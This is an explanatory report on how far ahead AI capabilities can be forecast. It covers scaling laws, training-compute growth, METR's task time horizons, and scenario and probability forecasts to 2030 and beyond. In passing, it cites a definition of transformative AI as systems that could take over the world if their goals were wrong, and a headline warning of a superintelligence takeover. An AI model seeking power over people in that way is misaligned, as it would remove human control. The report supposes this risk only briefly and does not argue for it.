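# How far ahead AI capabilities can be forecast while training compute grows quickly

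## What is being forecast when people forecast AI capabilities?

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments want such forecasts to time regulation, and companies want them before committing billions to data centres. The forecasts are mostly about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then refine these models into assistants, coding tools and agents, which carry out multi-step work with other software.

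Developers have increased the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. This growth has been unusually regular, but according to the same report, researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. The forecast horizon, meaning how far past its own date a forecast reaches, depends a great deal on what is being forecast.

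### Four objects

Inputs are the things that go into making AI, such as computing power, money, chips and data. In a typical input forecast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that by 2030 developers could train the largest models with 125 times as much compute, and that supplies of energy, chips and data would still allow it. Elsewhere it gives an increase of roughly 3,000-fold if fivefold annual growth continues to 2030. Those numbers match three and five years of the same growth (5³ = 125, 5⁵ = 3,125), so even with input forecasts it is worth checking the starting year and the assumed growth rate.

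An aggregate measure is one score that combines results on many tasks or benchmarks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, combined results on 170 tasks into a single number, the length of task that a system can handle (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). By extending the trend, METR projected that this length would pass one month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

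A specific capability is a named task that a system can or cannot do, such as proving a given open theorem. Published forecasts are often slightly broader. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

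Some forecasts are about effects on the world, such as lost jobs or driverless cars on ordinary streets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines, was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap probably comes from wording, since Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. But the two dates are still forecasts of different events, even if people call both "AI timelines".

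Running cost, speed and the number of copies a company can operate don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They are structural properties of future systems, and a forecaster can discuss them without naming any skill.

### Training, compute and effective compute

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it also uses computing power.

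Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. People also use "compute" loosely to mean the chips themselves or their speed, which is measured in operations per second.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for counting it. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

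C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10²⁶, more than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

Performance depends on training methods as well as raw operations, and those methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a given amount of compute yields. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Researchers combine the two trends in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, multiplied a fourfold annual rise in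 compute by a 2.5-fold annual rise in efficiency to get a tenfold annual rise in effective compute.

The second factor, efficiency, is much less certain. Researchers can calculate a model's training FLOP from its size and data, but they have to infer efficiency from how models perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year, though existing studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Using that range in Korinek's multiplication gives effective compute growth of between eightfold and 24-fold a year.

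### Scaling laws

The best-measured effect of extra training compute is on loss, which is a model's prediction error on text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2, in the usual natural-log units, means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 13.5%.

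Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. For compute, spent in the best way, theirs was

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

with L the loss and C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, so the loss falls by about 11%. Another factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million.

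Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a different form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these added losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

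For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. The first version of the field's most regular relationship had therefore given developers poor advice about how to divide compute between model size and data.

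The replacement also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Rounding accounted for part of the difference from the original values, and the original team confirmed that the rest arose because its fitting software had stopped too early.

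Small changes in exponents matter in extrapolation. If a developer splits compute optimally between size and data, both penalties shrink as C to the power −ab/(a+b). Halving them takes about 90 times the compute on Hoffmann's exponents and about 50 times on the corrected ones. The floor E matters more. Under the corrected formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, a drop of under 3%. Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, gives a drop of 11%. Curves with and without a floor can look much alike over the small models that Kaplan's team trained, but they diverge at larger scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even the formula with a floor predicted less accurately as the compute gap widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs held out for testing.

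Even a forecaster who predicted a model's loss exactly would not know what the model could do. Loss is an average over ordinary text, and one cannot tell from a loss of 1.92 whether a model can repair a program or find a proof. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

### Measures of ability

To measure something closer to skills, researchers use benchmarks, which are standardised tests with fixed tasks and a score. Chinchilla set a record in 2022 with 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models now score over 90%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

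Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The ECI uses scores from many benchmarks to place models on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. It does not saturate as long as some of its component benchmarks remain unsaturated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites this as an advantage and proposes using the index to track the speed of AI progress.

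The task time horizon is METR's measure, the one behind the month-long-task projection. Kwa and colleagues collected software tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, such as picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) or speeding up a piece of financial software (eight hours), and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model, a curve of success against task length:

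p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons are four to six times shorter when the required success rate is 80%.

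A task's length in minutes is the time a human takes to complete it, regardless of how long the AI takes. That time depends on who does the task. When METR tried tasks from its own codebase, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

### Four forms of answer

Forecasts differ in form as well as in what they predict. One example is the question of when an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of one month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. o3's time horizon is 110 minutes, so reaching one month would take about 6.5 doublings, and Kwa and colleagues measured one doubling every 207 days.

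| Form | An answer to the question |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | Around the end of 2028. |
| Probability distribution over dates | 10% by mid-2028, 50% by the end of 2029, 90% by mid-2031. |
| Scenario | By 2030 AI systems are like expert collaborators and complete many month-long digital tasks, because inputs kept growing and developers overcame current limits. |
| Conditional forecast | If the horizon keeps doubling every 207 days, around the end of 2028. If a doubling comes to take a year, late 2031. |

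The first and last rows are simple arithmetic from o3's release in April 2025. The percentages in the second row are invented to illustrate the format; Kwa and colleagues published a range. The scenario is condensed from one of four that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives no success rate for its "month-long tasks", making it a less precise answer to the question.

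Each kind of forecast has to be checked against events differently. Once the predicted event happens, anyone can count how many months a point forecast was off. A distribution is harder to prove wrong, because events given a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. Judging the forecaster therefore takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of them among the field's main weaknesses. The OECD's four scenarios are meant for planning. The OECD calls all of them "plausible", so if one came true, that would not refute the other three.

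A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true, and many point forecasts are conditional forecasts with unstated conditions. The end-of-2028 date in the table assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Reading it as the date when AI can do month-long jobs in a software firm also assumes that the test tasks resemble real work, a condition Kwa and colleagues attach to their own extrapolation. Forecasts that rely on growing compute also assume that developers will keep finding the money, chips and power to multiply it.

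## Do forecasters really stop at about three years?

Nobody seems to have published a rule that AI forecasts should stop at three years. The closest is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he compares prediction to looking into fog, where you can see clearly for "maybe one or two years then beyond that you have no idea".

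Hinton himself has forecast much further ahead than this. He expects AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, according to Fortune (2026), and in April 2025 he predicted superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. These forecasts give only a deadline or a very wide range. His nearer forecast, from December 2025, extends a measured trend. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected AI to handle month-long software engineering tasks within a few years because the length of tasks it can do was doubling about every seven months.

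Other people's stated limits differ in length and in what they apply to. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades scoring expert predictions, wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts' forecasts about world politics "declined toward chance five years out". Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned against relying on AI's present abilities "beyond a horizon of a few years". He meant this as a limit on one method and published a probability for 2030 in the same essay.

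Stopping at about three years is at most a habit, found mainly in detailed, dated best guesses about what AI systems will be doing. Forecasters also write about later years, but they usually leave out either the probabilities or the detail.

### Detail without odds

The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about the development of superhuman AI at a fictional company called OpenBrain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the story reaches superintelligence by early 2028. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so its main action covers just under three years.

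The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing an ending in which the AI race continues, they added a branch that leads to a slowdown. They wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the branch does not mark the point where they lost confidence in the story.

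Writing a story one period at a time makes each period consistent with the one before, but the whole story can be unlikely even if every step is likely. Suppose a story has six periods, and each has an 80% chance of going as written if the previous ones did. The chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

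A sceptic's reply, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, looks about as far ahead. It predicts, for example, that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders by the end of 2027. It also rejects the claim in *AI 2027* that by July 2027 people will be making games of 2025 quality in a month.

Official bodies writing about 2030 tend to publish several possible paths without ranking them. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses information up to October 2025, so it looks about five years ahead. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. If progress slows, they manage well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, they do many month-long professional tasks on a computer but still learn poorly from experience. If progress accelerates, they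 match or surpass people at cognitive work.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to these paths because they judge the uncertainty too great. They do score AI on nine abilities for each path, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, though they call the scores hypothetical. On their scale, 5 is roughly human level. On the accelerating path, AI scores 5 for seven abilities and 4 for the two that involve robots and handling objects.

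The nine experts they interviewed were more willing to forecast as far as 2030, and described levels of performance that matched the slowing and continuing paths. They expected faster gains in mathematics and programming than in robotics, but they thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and had low confidence about when any specific capability would arrive. A forecaster can apparently expect some skills to come sooner than others without being confident about the dates.

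The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range for 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writing team for its input. The British government has also published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* and the newer *AI Scenarios 2030* from its Government Office for Science. Both warn that scenarios are "not predictions".

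### Forecasts conditional on how capable AI becomes

Scenarios and probabilities can be combined. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030 and asked people how likely each was. They then asked what would happen to the American economy by 2030 and by 2050, overall and under each level. One co-author, Tetlock, doubts that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years out.

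The scenarios name skills:

- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

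A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Progress could be fast in one field and slow in another, so respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best overall match.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. After removing those who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts from industry and policy. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region changed the main results little.

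Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. The table combines the researchers' figures with those in their summary for general readers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Median annual GDP growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile |
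|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The median economist's unconditional forecast was growth of 2.5% a year in both periods, compared with about 2% in a typical official medium-term forecast. The groups' average probabilities were similar, but people within each group differed a lot. Among AI experts, the middle half of the probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

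Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI will be. They attribute only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts to disagreement about capabilities. This figure comes from their online thread and appears in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

The scenarios only describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI still has twenty years to improve before 2050, which should pull the three forecasts for that year together. They are fairly close. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The gap may be small partly because economists don't expect the state of AI in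 2030 to settle its state in 2050, so it doesn't prove that they think capabilities matter little.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the condition is worded. At the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 3.3% a year for 2025–2029 in the survey's rapid scenario. Jones and colleagues assume that AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, whereas Karger and colleagues told respondents only what AI could do, and reminded them that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.

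### Odds without detail

Many forecasters put dates on events more than five years away, though they mostly choose broad thresholds. Toby Ord, a philosopher who collected such forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, expects "transformative AI" around 2038. He means AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

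*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. He considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

Ord gives two arguments for distributions this wide. The first is that well-informed people disagree about the date, so someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. The second is that many of these people are unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo, whom the public associates with 2027, spreads his probability over decades.

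Ord prefers a wide distribution to no forecast because people have to act before the uncertainty is resolved. He compares a minister who waits for certainty, or picks whichever date is convenient, to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term and a 24% chance of it more than two terms after that. With those odds, it makes sense both to prepare for an early arrival and to start projects that take ten years to produce results, whereas a single date of 2030 would be a weak reason to do either.

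One objection is that an interval of 3 to 100 years can hardly turn out wrong. Ord partly accepts this, since he thinks "no idea when it will happen" sums up Kokotajlo's distribution better than "4 years" does. But a 28% chance within one presidential term is inconsistent with both dismissing the possibility and treating it as settled, so the forecast is still more informative than none. Such a distribution doesn't specify which skills AI will have in a given year, so it is of little use to a regulator who needs to know whether AI will be able to design a drug or run a laboratory in 2032.

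Forecasters sometimes predict specific abilities more than three years ahead and give odds. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute study mentioned earlier gave even odds that models would reach a particular score on FrontierMath problems by 2030. Such forecasts are less common than shorter-range ones, and they usually concern tests that already exist.

### Reasons for holding back

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists many reasons why such forecasts are hard to make and to trust. He belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that still publishes AI forecasts.

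Long-range forecasting is hard partly because forecasters get little feedback. People get better at forecasting by predicting, checking and correcting, and a ten-year forecast takes a decade to check. Habits that work over short periods may also fail over long ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about the next twenty years.

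Scoring makes this worse. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. With squared error as the score, a forecaster who always says 2% loses 0.0004 in each quiet year and 0.96 in the year the catastrophe happens. One who always says zero loses nothing in quiet years and 1 when it happens. If it happens after 49 quiet years, the forecaster who gave the right probability will have had the worse score for all 49 and will finish only slightly ahead, with a total loss of 0.98 against 1.00.

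Some evidence suggests that long-range forecasting is not hopeless. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead and achieved a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so always saying 50% would score 0.25. But 0.07 is less impressive if the events were rare. If 8% of the events occur, someone who gives every event an 8% chance also scores about 0.07, without being able to tell which are more likely. The lack of feedback on long-range forecasts is a good reason to distrust claims of skill. But feedback gets scarcer gradually as the range grows, so its absence doesn't justify a cutoff at year three.

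Questions may also be too ambiguous to have a clear answer. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even a count of FLOP depends on the numerical precision used and on whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of two changes the forecast date by only about five months, but the ambiguity about AGI could change it by many years.

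Vague terms aren't a particular problem for distant forecasts, though. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can usefully plan the climb through it, but once they are in the mist they can't agree on when they entered. This suggests that the term "AGI" is more useful in a forecast for 2040 than in one for next year.

Fear of embarrassment doesn't explain why forecasters would stop at three years. Mistakes about next year come to light soonest, yet next year is what forecasters are most willing to describe in detail. Nobody can hold Erdil to 2045 for another two decades. The risk to reputation is still a good reason to publish a distribution instead of a single year. Ord notes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", and he expects this to happen to *AI 2027*.

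Some questions lose their meaning as the world changes. A few of Karger's respondents doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure after very rapid AI progress, and wondered whether it would include economic activity in space. Some thought the United States might no longer exist. This problem does get worse the further ahead a question looks. Sempere's partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, which costs more and is tedious.

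We would learn the answers to other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, too late for them to be useful. And if a forecast of high risk leads governments to reduce the risk, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. These are serious problems for forecasts of catastrophe, but they hardly affect a forecast about whether AI will be able to repair a power station in 2033.

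Sempere's most serious objection is that forecasters may not have thought of the right possibility. Updating on evidence only moves probability between hypotheses a forecaster has already listed, so it can't favour one that is missing. Sempere writes that observers in general failed to foresee the rise of large language models, and he singles out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike the other objections, this one explains why forecasts of named skills should suffer more than forecasts of broad thresholds. A broad threshold such as "AI that outperforms people at every task" covers skills that nobody has thought of yet.

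Sempere thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, so he doesn't recommend giving it up. He warns that scenario planning might require even more assumptions about how events will unfold.

### Why present abilities are a poor guide

Erdil (2025) develops the same objection with examples in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. A table in a business magazine is weak evidence of what specialists expected, but Erdil gives other examples. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would only do tasks for which a programmer could write out the steps. Later in the decade,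 economists described AI as a tool for making predictions, just before systems that generate text and images became dominant.

A numerical forecast can contain the same mistake. Erdil reconstructs an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of AI's effect on output over ten years. In this estimate, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and about 23% of those would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. A productivity gain of about 17.6% on those tasks raises total output by about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a better version of current language models, but he objects to keeping the 20% fixed for a decade, because it describes what models could affect in 2023.

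He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he starts from the human brain. He estimates that current developers can already match the brain's computing power and, on most tasks, the data a person learns from. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found through a very long search.

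Erdil puts an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP on the compute needed to find an algorithm for human-level AI, and estimates that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He assumes that the required amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have used and the upper limit. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three more orders of magnitude. That is 3 of the remaining 15 (20%) if developers have used 10³⁰ FLOP so far, or 3 of 19 (about 16%) if they have used 10²⁶. He halves the higher figure to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

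The result depends heavily on that upper limit, which comes from thermodynamics and could be far above what the search requires. If 10³⁹ were enough, the same calculation from 10³⁰ would give 3 in 9, or 33%, before the halving. The method also gives no dates for particular skills. At most, it suggests that scientific reasoning will come before perception and movement, because evolution has had much longer to refine the algorithms people use to see and move.

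## How quickly does uncertainty grow over three years?

Forecasts can go badly wrong even for quantities with a long measured trend, because a small error in the growth rate compounds every year and the rate can change. Training compute is a good place to start because its record is long and its growth has been fairly steady in recent years.

### The record of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published early estimates of the compute used to train well-known AI systems, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of full speed. They aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two methods agreed to within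 10%.

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled only about every two years. Amodei and Hernandez thought the faster growth could last several more years, though they warned that no one can tell from past trends how long it will last. In the summer of 2018, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

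Growth in training compute did slow. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued for three years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of late 2020 would have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest model of that year, OpenAI's GPT-3, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 800 times less. Some of the gap arises because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually high starting point, with most of its compute going into simulating games to generate training data.

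Sevilla and Roldán, of Epoch AI, returned to the question in May 2024 with far more data. Among models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out, compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Sevilla and Roldán suggest, though they aren't confident, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale them up easily until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The rate since 2018 also depends on which models they count, and falls to 3.3-fold a year if they include AlphaGo Zero and a related system.

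They also checked whether growth of four- to fivefold a year would have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, this rate gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the prediction is 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

This is an easy test, since Sevilla and Roldán measured the growth rate on data that included both models. They also estimated growth using only data up to June 2020, and found that compute grew 3.2-fold a year among notable models in general and 6.9-fold a year at the frontier. Those rates give roughly 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 falls between them. A forecaster in 2020 using either rate could therefore have predicted the compute of the largest model almost three years ahead to within about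 a factor of three, which is far better than the 2018 trend would have done.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently gives the growth in training compute as fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the top five language models. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year and lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out after Sevilla and Roldán published their rates, so it is a fairer test of them. It falls between the estimates from five years of growth from GPT-3, which are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at fourfold a year and 1.1 × 10²⁷ at fivefold.

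### Where the growth came from

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI found that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the 4.17-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details about different models.

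Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Longer runs and larger clusters both cost more, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting energy and each run's share of hardware costs. The newer figure on Epoch AI's dashboard is 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute, though the match may be partly coincidental because the rates cover different periods.

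This breakdown matters for forecasts because one part may stop growing before the others. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier training runs could reach that length around 2027.

### Three years of compute

If training compute grows fivefold each year, it rises 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the three-year increase would be nearly twice that factor.

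Training compute would grow 64-fold over three years if it increased fourfold a year, and 216-fold if it increased sixfold, which is only about 3.4 times as much. A 125-fold increase would take three years at the central rate of fivefold a year, about three and a half years at the slow rate and 2.7 years at the fast one. Someone who used the central rate to plan a data centre or a regulation based on compute would be wrong about the date by a few months if growth followed the slow or fast rate instead.

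Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold over three years, so the high end is 27 times the low end. Anyone forecasting effective compute has to add this uncertainty to the uncertainty about training compute.

### Three years of task length

The spread can be even wider for AI capabilities, at least on METR's measure, the 50% task time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. They suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, since o3 lay above the long-run trend, but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in the trend for those years alone.

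In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days counting only models since 2023 and 89 days counting only those since 2024. A forecaster could reasonably extend either the long trend or the recent one.

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR can currently measure reliably, according to its model-tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table shows the time horizon each doubling time would produce, alongside the range for training compute. A working month is again 167 hours.

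| Years ahead | Compute at 4x and 6x a year | Spread | Time horizon if it doubles every 207 or 89 days | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x and 6x | 1.5 | 54 hours or 1.6 working months | 5 |
| 2 | 16x and 36x | 2.3 | 1.1 working months or 2.3 working years | 26 |
| 3 | 64x and 216x | 3.4 | 3.7 working months or 40 working years | 129 |

After one year, the time horizon has grown 3.4-fold on the slow trend and 17-fold on the fast one. After three years, it has grown about 39-fold or about 5,000-fold. The slow trend then gives a horizon of four months of work, enough for a substantial software project. The fast trend gives forty years, the length of a whole career, and it isn't clear what a single task of that length would be.

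The table's comparison is slightly biased against the time horizon, however, because it uses the uncertainty about one trend for compute but two trends from different periods for task length. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time in their long trend was 166 to 240 days. That implies growth of between 24-fold and 97-fold over three years, and this spread, a factor of about 4, is hardly wider than the one for compute. Nearly all of the factor of 129 comes from not knowing which trend will continue. Compute would also look much less predictable if a forecaster had to choose between today's rate and the one Amodei and Hernandez measured in 2018, which differ by a factor of 12 after three years.

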